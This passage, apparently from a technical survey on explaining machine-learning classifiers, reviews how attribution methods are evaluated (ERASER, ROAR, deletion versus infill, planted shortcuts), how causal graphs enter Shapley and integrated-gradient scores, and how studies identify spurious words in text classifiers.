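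Both designs give the explanation method an advantage, because the researchers know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed this advantage in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers, including some for medical X-rays, on data with planted signals such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They then tested whether the explanations would alert someone who didn't know which signal to expect.

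The attribution methods were ineffective in this setting, especially for the blur. A blurred background has no outline, and a map that highlights the background looks much the same whether the classifier is using the blur or something else there. LIME's inventors had noted the same problem with sepia-toned photographs. The methods also sometimes pointed to a planted signal when the classifier didn't rely on it.

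These findings reduce the value of attribution for audits more than the theorem does. An auditor who already suspects a tag can cover it up and rerun the classifier, so she hardly needs a saliency map. Attribution would be most valuable for finding something she had not thought of, but it did worst at that. It can still succeed when the shortcut is a distinct object that a person would recognise as out of place, as the Clever Hans case shows.

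Planted shortcuts are artificial and usually predict the label almost perfectly, so a classifier relies on them heavily. A natural shortcut, such as "free" in book reviews, is only one of many words that influence the prediction. A method that misses a planted shortcut would probably miss a weaker natural one too, but a method that finds the planted one may still miss the natural one.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

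Most classifiers have no planted shortcut, so researchers commonly test explanations by removing words or pixels and measuring the change in the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) established two such measures for text in *ERASER*, a collection of tasks for testing explanations. Take the highest-scoring words of a text, for example the top 20%. Then:

comprehensiveness = output for the full text − output without the selected words

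sufficiency = output for the full text − output for the selected words alone

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because deleting the words it identifies greatly weakens the prediction, and a low sufficiency score, because those words alone are enough to support the prediction.

The two measures capture different things. Suppose that an explanation of the review with "superb" and "brilliant" selects only "superb". If either word is enough for a positive verdict, neither deleting "superb" nor keeping only "superb" changes the prediction. Both measures are 0, so the explanation is sufficient but not comprehensive. If both words are necessary, both measures are 1, so the explanation is comprehensive but not sufficient. Reporting both measures therefore distinguishes these two cases, which the Shapley values did not.

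Both measures favour some methods over others. A deletion test, for example, is likely to favour occlusion, which is also based on deletion. The edited texts are also unlike anything in the training data, which alone may change the output.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to solve the second problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), works as follows:

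1. Compute attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on altered images, so a fall in its accuracy can't be explained by the images being unfamiliar. If the scores identified the pixels that mattered, removing the highest-scoring pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing the same number of random pixels.

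Retraining makes a large difference. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a network trained on images with 90% of their pixels removed at random still classified more than 60% of images correctly. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients identified important pixels no better than random selection. Some variants of SmoothGrad that average squared gradients did clearly better.

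But ROAR tests a retrained network, not the original one. An explanation that correctly gives the flu classifier's Celsius column all the importance would fail the test, because the retrained classifier could use the Fahrenheit column instead. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also share information, so a poor result may mean that the information was available elsewhere in the image. ROAR measures whether the selected features hold information that the rest of the input lacks, as LOCO does for single features. This can be useful to know, but it doesn't show how much the original model depends on those features.

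### The verdict depends on how words are removed

Deletion without retraining does test the original model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the result depends on the method of deletion in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by attention weights or by gradients, kept the top 20%, and either cut out the rest (*deletion*) or replaced them with tokens from other texts, excluding tokens that would give away the label (*infill*).

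Their measure is the share of the prediction that survives:

retention = (output for the edited text − output for an empty text) / (output for the full text − output for an empty text)

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for a positive verdict and an empty text a score of 0.50, a difference of 0.28. When every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" is deleted, the score is 0.72. That is 0.22 above the empty text, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. When the other words are infilled instead of deleted, the score is 0.61 and the retention is only 0.39.

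Random tokens might also have reached a retention of 0.79. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeat the test with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and report the *win rate*, the share of random sets that the explanation beats. An explanation with a win rate of 50% is no better than chance. In the example, the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill.

For some models the choice decides the verdict. The table shows four results, including three for a task in which the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another:

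| Model, task and ranking | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the first row, attention is either a good guide to Llama's predictions or worse than a random choice. This may be because the replacement words create new relations between the two sentences. The gap was reversed for most models on long reviews, perhaps because cutting 80% of a long text leaves very little that resembles a review.

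Such large gaps were unusual. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and switching between deletion and infill moved attention's win rate across that threshold in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. On short texts the median gap was only 1.7 percentage points, but nobody can tell in advance which combinations will be exceptions.

Masking, a third way of removing words, replaces them with a token for unknown words, and it gave still lower results. In a small test with GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with masking. Basu and Chakraborty consider masking unsuitable for models of this type because it produces degenerate outputs. Attention's win rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts that asked GPT-2 for the same judgement on the same reviews.

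Comparison with random sets also showed that some explanations were actively misleading. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method had win rates below 50%. Most of these used gradients, which often scored words such as "a" at the start of a sentence highest. Win rates slightly below 50% may be due to chance, but some were far lower, such as 29.5% for gradients in GPT-2 on sentence pairs.

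Without the comparison to random sets, these failures can look like successes. Basu and Chakraborty applied both approaches to the written reasoning of larger models, removing whole steps instead of words. They counted an ERASER score above 0.5 as a pass. The two approaches disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those the selected steps passed only under ERASER. For one Llama model on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95, but the selected steps beat only 19% of the random sets, because removing almost any steps ruined the answer. The number of disagreements depends on the chosen cut-offs, but the Llama example would fail the random comparison under any sensible cut-off.

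An explanation that appeals to people still needs such a test. For three models on the sentence pairs, Basu and Chakraborty correlated the win rates with how well the selected tokens matched those that human annotators had marked as important. The correlations were all below 0.04 in absolute value.

### Models that don't need the input

Large language models pose another difficulty for deletion tests, because they can often answer without the deleted words. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such a model may still predict a sentiment from what it learned in training when no words expressing one remain. It may also refuse to answer because the text has become too strange, or change its answer because a comma is missing. Their paper is about explanations that models write themselves, but these objections apply equally to a list of high-scoring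 tokens.

If the prediction stays the same after the highest-scoring words are removed, the explanation may be wrong, since the words weren't needed. But the model may also have used the words when they were present and defaulted to the same prediction when they weren't. Deletion alone can't distinguish these two cases, but replacing a word with its opposite often can. If changing "gorgeous" to "hideous" reverses the prediction, the model was using the word. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that synthetic texts can contain patterns of their own that a model picks up. They also recommend accounting for random variation between runs, which a user can do by running the unedited text repeatedly to see how much the output changes.

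Developers can avoid part of the problem by training a model on text with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked tokens at many different masking rates. During training, a mask marks a position with no information, so masking a token later to measure its effect doesn't create an unfamiliar kind of input. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

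That solution has to be in place before training. Someone auditing a model trained without it is limited to removing the words in more than one way, comparing each result with the effect of removing random words, and treating a feature as confirmed when the results agree.

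## Attribution and causation when features depend on one another

Many people who act on importance scores need to know what a feature does outside the classifier. Deleting words or covering pixels doesn't show this. The best-known warning about this problem comes from medicine.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One model, which learned readable rules, linked asthma to a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers decided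 against using them on patients because the networks might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see.

Caruana and colleagues found the asthma effect again in a newer additive model trained on data from 14,199 patients. The model depends on asthma, which was associated with survival, but this doesn't mean that patients with asthma can safely stay at home. They survived because of the intensive care, and a hospital that followed the model's predictions would take that care away. A better attribution method wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the features described patients on arrival, not their later treatment.

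### The Table 2 fallacy

If treatment had been one of the features, the coefficient for asthma might well have changed sign, because it would have reflected the difference between patients who received the same care. A feature's *total effect* is the change in the outcome when someone changes the feature and everything it affects changes too. Its *direct effect* is the change in the outcome when someone changes the feature but holds the other features fixed. Some coefficients in a regression can be total effects and others direct effects, and the table of coefficients doesn't show which are which.

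Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the resulting mistake *The Table 2 Fallacy*, after the table in which medical papers usually print their regression coefficients. Suppose each year of age raises blood pressure by 0.3 points directly and also adds 0.2 kilograms of body weight, and each kilogram raises blood pressure by one point. A linear regression on both features gives these coefficients:

| Feature | Coefficient | Total effect |
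|---|---|---|
| Weight (kilograms) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Age (years) | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.5 |

The coefficient for weight is a total effect because the regression adjusts for age, which influences both weight and blood pressure. The coefficient for age leaves out the effect age has through weight. Dropping weight from the regression would give the total effect of age, 0.5, but dropping age would distort the coefficient for weight. The analyst therefore needs a separate regression for each causal question, and has to know which features affect which to choose which ones to include.

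Hidden confounders can also bias coefficients. In Westreich and Greenland's example, a regression estimates the effect of HIV on strokes and adjusts for smoking. An unrecorded cause of both smoking and strokes could bias the smoking coefficient without biasing the HIV coefficient.

### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019), noticed that the average output in a partial dependence plot has the same form as a standard formula from causal inference, the *back-door adjustment*. If C stands for all the other features, the two are

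partial dependence at x = average of f(x, C)

E[Y | do(Xⱼ = x)] = average of E[Y | Xⱼ = x, C]

Both averages use the values of C in the whole population, not only among people who happen to have Xⱼ = x. The plot therefore shows the feature's total effect on the outcome under three conditions:

1. The model's output is close to the true expected outcome for every relevant combination of features.
2. The feature doesn't affect any of the features in C.
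3. The features in C block every *back-door path*, which is a non-causal route between the feature and the outcome, such as one through a common cause.

In the blood pressure example, the plot for weight has a slope of 1.0, which is the total effect. The plot for age has a slope of 0.3, which differs from the total effect because age affects weight, violating the second condition. Accuracy on test data gives some support to the first condition but none to the other two, which concern how the data were generated.

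Even if all three conditions held for asthma, its plot would show only how asthma affected survival in hospitals that gave these patients intensive care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how admission affects survival, which the plot would not show.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

SHAP can fill in unknown features in two ways. The *marginal* version draws their values from their overall distribution, and the *conditional* version draws them from their distribution given the known features. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional", which can mislead because the intervention changes the model's input rather than anything in the real world.

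The difference shows up even in the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂. Suppose both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1).

| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so their scores are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.6. Feature x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.4.

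Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They distinguish a patient's real temperature from the number entered into the program. The entries cause the program's output, and changing one entry leaves the others alone, even if the real quantities affect one another. The expected output after fixing some entries is therefore an average over the usual values of the rest, which is the marginal version. Computing it requires no causal knowledge about patients. They object that the conditional version credits features the model never uses, such as x₂ here.

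Lundberg and Lee treated the marginal version as an approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is the right one and warn against "improving" it. In their experiments on linear models, marginal scores came closer than conditional ones to the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. But that product is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments show how far apart the two versions are, not which one is right.

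One argument for the conditional version is that real features are rarely independent. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) warns that explanations which ignore strong dependence can be very wrong, even for a simple linear model. One reason is that marginal averages include patients who couldn't exist. Conditional scores can also reveal proxies. If x₁ is a neighbourhood's average income and x₂ is an applicant's ethnicity, the marginal score correctly shows that the model doesn't use ethnicity, while the conditional score shows that its predictions still vary with ethnicity. An auditor could reasonably want both scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares them in a fairness test on four prediction tasks from US census data.

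Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the score to suit the application. They favor marginal scores when the explanation should be "true to the model", for example when a loan applicant wants to know what the lender's model responds to, and conditional scores when it should be "true to the data", for example when biologists are looking for informative genes. This resolves much of the dispute, since the two sides were answering different questions. But being true to the data doesn't make a score causal. The conditional scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are the same whether x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₁ or something else causes both.

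*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how a causal reading of attribution scores can mislead. In its example, 15% of patients have diabetes, which raises blood glucose by 40 points, and each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4 points. By the paper's formula, a glucose reading of 130 means a 21% chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate, but a 99% chance after 20 grams and less than 0.1% after 100 grams. A large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes. Carbohydrates therefore get a negative conditional score when intake is high, as if a big breakfast protected people from diabetes. They act as a suppressor, and causal researchers call the underlying problem *collider bias* because two causes, diabetes and carbohydrates, "collide" in glucose.

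Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the other features as set by intervention instead of observed. If someone set the glucose level directly, knowing what a person ate for breakfast would not help predict diabetes, so carbohydrates score zero. The method needs a causal graph, and its scores still aren't causal effects. In this example, glucose keeps a high score although it is a consequence of diabetes, not a cause.

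### Attribution methods that use a causal graph

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. Several methods use such a graph to credit a feature for its influence on other features.

*Asymmetric Shapley values*, which Frye, Rowat and Feige introduced in 2020, keep the conditional expectation but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders and replaces "we know that x₂ = 1" with "someone sets x₂ to 1". If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ changes the expected value of x₁. If a common cause explains the correlation, setting x₂ does not change x₁, so the scores equal the marginal ones.

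The table shows the scores these methods give for f = x₁ at (1, 1), with the same correlation of 0.8. The last column covers edge intervention and Causal Integrated Gradients, two methods from 2026 that give the same scores here.

| What explains the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal Shapley | Edge intervention and Causal IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
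| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| A hidden common cause, with no arrow between them | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

If x₂ causes x₁, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the expected output by 0.8, and raising x₁ by the same amount raises it by 1. A complete method can't report both of these total effects, because they add up to 1.8 and its scores have to add up to 1, the total change in the output. These are all effects on the model's output, so a causal graph of the patients' features wouldn't have corrected how the pneumonia model used asthma.

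*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the arrows of the graph, including those from the features to the output. A feature's score is the sum of the credit on its outgoing arrows. In the paper's example, x₂ equals x₁ plus a contribution of its own, and the output is the larger of the two features. The input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the baseline output is 0. Causal Shapley values give x₁ a score of 0.75 and x₂ a score of 1.25, because when x₂ is set to 2, it also gets credit for what it inherited from x₁. Edge intervention gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of 0.5.

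Asymmetric Shapley values would also give 1.5 and 0.5 there, but they differ from edge intervention when a feature's direct influence interacts with the features it affects. If the output is x₁·x₂ and everything starts at zero, asymmetric values give each feature 1, while edge intervention gives 1.33 to x₁ and 0.67 to x₂, because x₁ can also get credit for combining with the final value of x₂.

In a synthetic test with a neural network, edge intervention had an average error of 6.8, compared with 19.8 for the next best method. But Sun and colleagues calculated the correct scores by splitting each feature into one copy per arrow and applying asymmetric causal Shapley values to the copies. That comes close to their own definition of a correct score, so the result is weak evidence on whether someone with a different definition should prefer the method.

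*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts the straight-line method to causal graphs. The method splits each feature's change along the line into a part that its causes predict and a remainder. The feature keeps credit for the remainder, and its causes receive credit for the predicted part. If x₂ causes x₁ in the example above, x₂ predicts 0.8 of the change in x₁, which leaves 0.2 for x₁ itself. The scores still add up to the total change in output. The method is much faster than Shapley methods and can handle thousands of features.

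Michiels and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features. They calculated how much setting each feature to its actual value, instead of its baseline, changes the model's expected output, given the values of the other features that have no causes in the graph. They then ranked the features by this effect and compared the result with the ranking by attribution score. For features at the top of the graph, the rank correlation was nearly perfect. Causal Shapley values did almost as well, while conditional SHAP and ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse.

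The test conditions were favourable to the method: a linear model fitted with the lasso, a correct graph at most two arrows deep, and the true equations linking the features. A version that had to learn the equations from data did almost as well, though it still had the correct graph. Causal Shapley values had only a small sampling budget, which the researchers cut further at 464 features and above. The test also did not use the sizes of the scores, and it measured effects on the model's output rather than on the real target.

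### Wrong graphs and learned graphs

Analysts working with real data are not given a correct graph, so Michiels and colleagues ran a second test in which they deliberately made the graph less accurate. The test used simulated cells with more than 2,000 genes. A small network of regulator genes drove the simulation, and the method had to rank those regulators at the top. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, the method scored 97.8 with the correct graph.

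| Change to the regulator network | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversing arrows does the most damage, since it moves credit from causes to effects. Adding false arrows does little harm, probably because the software finds no relationship to fit and gives them a weight near zero. I would not rely on that in practice, because these false arrows were placed at random. A person or an algorithm is most likely to draw a false arrow between two features that are correlated, which gives the software a relationship to fit.

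Missing variables are also a problem. When Michiels and colleagues removed one of a feature's two causes from the graph in the synthetic data, the median error in the indirect effects rose from about 29% to between 74% and 79%. They say the method is not meant for debugging a model.

An analyst without a graph can try to learn one. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the *PC algorithm*, which starts with a connection between every pair of variables and removes the connection between any two that are independent once certain others are known. It then uses the pattern of independence to turn as many of the remaining connections as it can into arrows from cause to effect. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each arrow. Causal SHAP multiplies each feature's score by its share of the estimated causal effects on the target, then rescales the scores so that they add up correctly.

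Different graphs can produce the same data. All three explanations in the table for f = x₁ are compatible with the same two normally distributed features and the same correlation, so no amount of data on those features could distinguish between them. But the asymmetric score for x₂ is 0.8, 0 or 0.4, depending on the explanation. Data on additional variables can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow, but the PC algorithm relies on the assumption that no hidden variable affects the data. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and plan to relax it.

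In one of Ng and colleagues' synthetic data sets, smoking and stress raise both coffee consumption and the risk of lung cancer, and coffee has no effect on cancer. The PC algorithm recovers this causal graph, and Causal SHAP gives coffee a score of zero, compared with 1.95 from Kernel SHAP. Ng and colleagues count the zero as a success, which is correct if the question is what causes cancer. But Causal SHAP gives zero to every feature with no causal path to the target, even if the model uses it. Kernel SHAP's score suggests that this model does use coffee, so an auditor who relied on Causal SHAP would miss it.

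On two medical data sets without a known causal graph, Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how well the model predicted. Causal SHAP beat the next best method by less than 0.001 in area under the ROC curve, far less than the variation between runs. A method can do well on this test by ranking predictive features highly, whether or not they are causes.

### Measuring effects with edited reviews

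For text, people can carry out the intervention themselves. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a benchmark that starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Writers edited each review to change what it said about one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) while leaving the others alone. The originals and edited versions total 15,089 texts. Other people then rated each text, both overall and for each aspect.

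Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so a classifier's average output for reviews that praise the food mixes the effects of both. Comparing its predictions for a review and a copy that differs only in what it says about the food isolates the food's effect. If the classifier predicts four stars for the original and two for a copy that calls the food bad, that change lowered the prediction for that review by two stars.

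Abraham and colleagues used these differences to score methods that estimate a concept's effect on a classifier without seeing the edits. One simple baseline finds a different, real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the classifier's output for it with the output for the original review. This baseline was competitive with much more elaborate methods.

The edits measure how the classifier responds to a concept, not how food affects a diner's opinion. They change several words at once, so they can't show which word mattered. A writer who makes the food sound worse may also make the whole review sound angrier. But the edits don't require a causal graph, because the writer holds the other aspects fixed by hand.

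## Sorting candidate words in text classifiers

Paying writers to edit thousands of reviews, as was done for CEBaB, is expensive, and a text classifier can have hundreds of words with large coefficients. A cheaper approach is to search the existing data for sentences that are nearly alike except for one word. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) built a procedure on this idea that treats words with large coefficients only as candidates.

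The study used four collections of short texts: sentences from film reviews, sentences from Kindle book reviews, Wikipedia comments and tweets. The reviews were labelled positive or negative, and the comments and tweets toxic or non-toxic. For each collection, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to word counts and kept the words whose coefficients exceeded 1.0 in absolute value, or 0.7 for tweets. This left 270 to 366 words per collection. In the film-review list, "seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a larger negative coefficient than "failure", which shows why a further step was needed.

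### Matching sentences

For each sentence s that contains a candidate word w, the procedure removes w and searches the other sentences for the most similar context around a different word. A context is the five words on either side, which BERT converts into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two contexts are. With labels of 1 and −1, the estimated effect of the word is

τ_w = (1/N) · Σₛ (yₛ − yₛ*)

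where the sum runs over the N sentences that contain w, yₛ is the sentence's label and yₛ* is the label of its match. Statisticians call this an *average treatment effect*, the quantity that a medical trial estimates by comparing treated and untreated patients.

The positive sentence "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched the negative "it's rare to see a movie that", which adds 1 − (−1) = 2 to the sum for "refreshing". The positive sentence "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin", which is also positive, so the pair adds 0 to the sum for "spielberg". If most matches for "spielberg" add 0, the word is probably spurious.

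The estimate depends on the quality of the matches. Suppose "spielberg" occurs in 20 positive sentences and 2 negative ones, labeled +1 and −1, so that its average label is 18/22, or 0.82. If the matches were no better than random sentences, their labels would average about zero, because the data contain equal numbers of each class. The estimated effect would then be about 0.82, which is just the correlation that made the word a candidate.

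Wang and Culotta found spurious and genuine words with very similar estimated effects, so they used a second classifier to sort words into the two groups. Its inputs are the estimated effect, several measures of match quality and the word's original coefficient. Two people labelled the training words, using a standard that counts "boring", but not "free", as a genuine reason for a negative label.

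| Texts | Words labelled | Spurious | AUC, same collection | AUC, trained on the other collection for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 264 | 90 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 219 | 119 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 113 | 40 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 117 | 72 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

All the labelled Kindle words had large coefficients, but more than half were spurious. The Kindle word classifier has an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.657, so when it compares a spurious word with a genuine one, it ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

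For film reviews, the word classifier gave the average similarity of the matches a coefficient of 1.3 and the estimated effect only 0.8, so it relied more on how close the matches were than on whether their labels differed. One plausible reason is that words of praise and blame often occur in stock phrases, which are easy to match, while names appear in more varied contexts. Whether a word occurs in stock phrases may help to sort it, but doesn't measure its causal effect.

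### Who gains when spurious words go

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious, and tested it on two groups of sentences. The spurious word points to the correct label in the majority group, such as a positive sentence with "spielberg", and to the wrong label in the minority group, such as a negative sentence with "spielberg".

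On the minority group, the AUC rose by up to 20% for film reviews and up to 30% for Kindle reviews, but on the majority group it fell by about 20% for both. Because the majority group was larger, overall performance gradually declined. Removing the words is therefore a poor choice if new data will resemble the training data, but a good one if associations such as the one between "Spielberg" and positive reviews are expected to fail.

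### Retraining on counterfactual reviews

In a follow-up, Wang and Culotta left the words in the classifier and changed the training data instead. The procedure, known as *counterfactual data augmentation*, works as follows:

1. Take the words with large coefficients. The threshold was 1.0 for single sentences and 0.4 for whole reviews.
2. For each word, find the most similar context that contains a different candidate word and has the opposite label. Keep the word as causal if the similarity of this *closest opposite match* exceeds 0.95.
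3. Replace every causal word in a training text with an antonym whose coefficient has the opposite sign, and reverse the text's label.
4. Train a new classifier on the original and altered texts together.

The negative sentence about a free book that sounded boring is paired with a new positive sentence about a free book that sounded interesting. "Free" now appears in both classes, and its coefficient shrinks from −1.41 to −0.92. The coefficient of "awesome" grows from 0.58 to 1.84.

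Coefficients alone were a poor guide to which words were causal. Annotators judged only 76 of the 194 Kindle words above the threshold to be causal, and 80 of the 198 from film-review sentences. The proportion was much higher among the words selected by matching, where 19 of the 23 Kindle words and 27 of the 32 film-review words were causal. But those 19 are only a quarter of the 76 causal Kindle words that annotators found. Matching misses a causal word if it never appears in a matchable sentence, and Wang and Culotta acknowledge that a small data set may contain no good match.

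A similarity threshold of 0.95 is also a loose standard. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" have nearly identical contexts and scored 0.977, but "It was a boring read" and "The book was great and long", whose contexts differ more, scored 0.998.

The researchers tested the retrained classifiers on the original test texts and on versions that people had edited just enough to reverse the label. The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly.

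| Texts added to the training data | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Antonym swaps, causal words found by matching | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Antonym swaps, causal words chosen by people from the candidates | 76.0 | 81.8 | 88.2 | 66.2 |
| Antonym swaps, causal words chosen by people from all words | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
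| Reviews edited by people | 81.8 | 86.9 | not tested | not tested |

The original Kindle classifier barely beat chance on the edited texts. The fully automatic version gained 11 to 13 points on these two edited sets. When people chose causal words from the whole vocabulary, scores on the original texts fell 7 points for film reviews and almost 14 for Kindle reviews, though Wang and Culotta describe the loss as slight. Only training on reviews that people had edited improved one score without lowering the other.

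For models without coefficients, they suggest taking candidates from another explanation method, such as Martens and Provost's search for words whose removal changes the class. They tested no such method, so the results don't show whether attribution scores would supply good candidates. They did retrain an LSTM on data enlarged using the automatically chosen words, and it gained 4 points on the edited film reviews and lost 12 on the originals.

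### Who decides what is genuine

Both studies rely on people to decide which words are genuine. The annotators agreed on 96% of words, which shows that they shared an understanding of the label, but that understanding can change with the task. "Typo" is missing from general lists of sentiment words, yet it is a real complaint in a Kindle review. Someone studying readers' opinions of an author's plots could reasonably call it spurious.

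The studies also give each word a single verdict, though many words have different effects in different sentences. Wang and Culotta's example is "joke", which is favourable in a remark about a man who tells funny jokes but unfavourable in "This movie is a joke". An average effect near zero could mean that a word has no effect in any sentence or that its positive and negative effects cancel out.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, list this use of "spurious", for features that correlate with a label for no apparent reason, as one of several in the field. They call it appealing but somewhat subjective. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the idea formally. A classifier is *counterfactually invariant* to part of its input if changing that part would leave the prediction the same. This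 definition is precise, but an analyst must first decide which parts of the input ought to be irrelevant.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, avoid the judgement altogether. They argue that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label, because context can always change what the word contributes. For a task with two balanced classes, the condition is

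P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ

Any departure from it is spurious, even for "amazing". They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews and that a company sorting reviews may want to use this. But they object that the correlation reflects how often people use the word in each kind of review, so a classifier can use it without understanding sentences.

This definition comes with a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences carry a given label, the test computes

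z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

Gardner and colleagues model human bias by assuming that a writer discards a share r of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label, which raises P(y | xᵢ) to 1/(2 − r). If r = 0.1, the probability is 0.526, and z is about 0.5 after 100 occurrences, which is indistinguishable from chance, but 5.3 after 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes more words fail the test.

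These small correlations seem to affect neural networks. The researchers gave single words to a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 with the lowest. The network's average probability for that label differed by 8 to 15 percentage points between the two groups, even though the high group included ordinary words such as "for" and "near". One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the difference in real sentences may be smaller.

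By this standard, Wang and Culotta's altered reviews remove one spurious correlation and strengthen another, since "free" loses influence and "awesome" gains it. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, the practical way to remove single-word correlations through editing is for about half of the edits to change the label. In a set of edited film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the correlations were as strong as before. They nearly disappeared in a set of yes/no questions where, for a typical word, 43% of edits reversed the label.

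Balancing every word across classes is neither sufficient nor realistic. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once in each class, so the set passes Gardner's test. A classifier can still memorise that "very good" is positive and misclassify "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would fix this, but balancing ever longer combinations eventually leaves nothing to learn. In Eisenstein's model of restaurant reviews, every word is uninformative only if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use negation. He concludes that finding the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

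### "Titanic" and "not"

Joshi and colleagues reply that Gardner's definition lumps together words that a classifier should ignore and words that it must use. They describe a word by two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the word would change the label, among texts that contain the word and have the label.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the word would produce the label, among texts that have neither.

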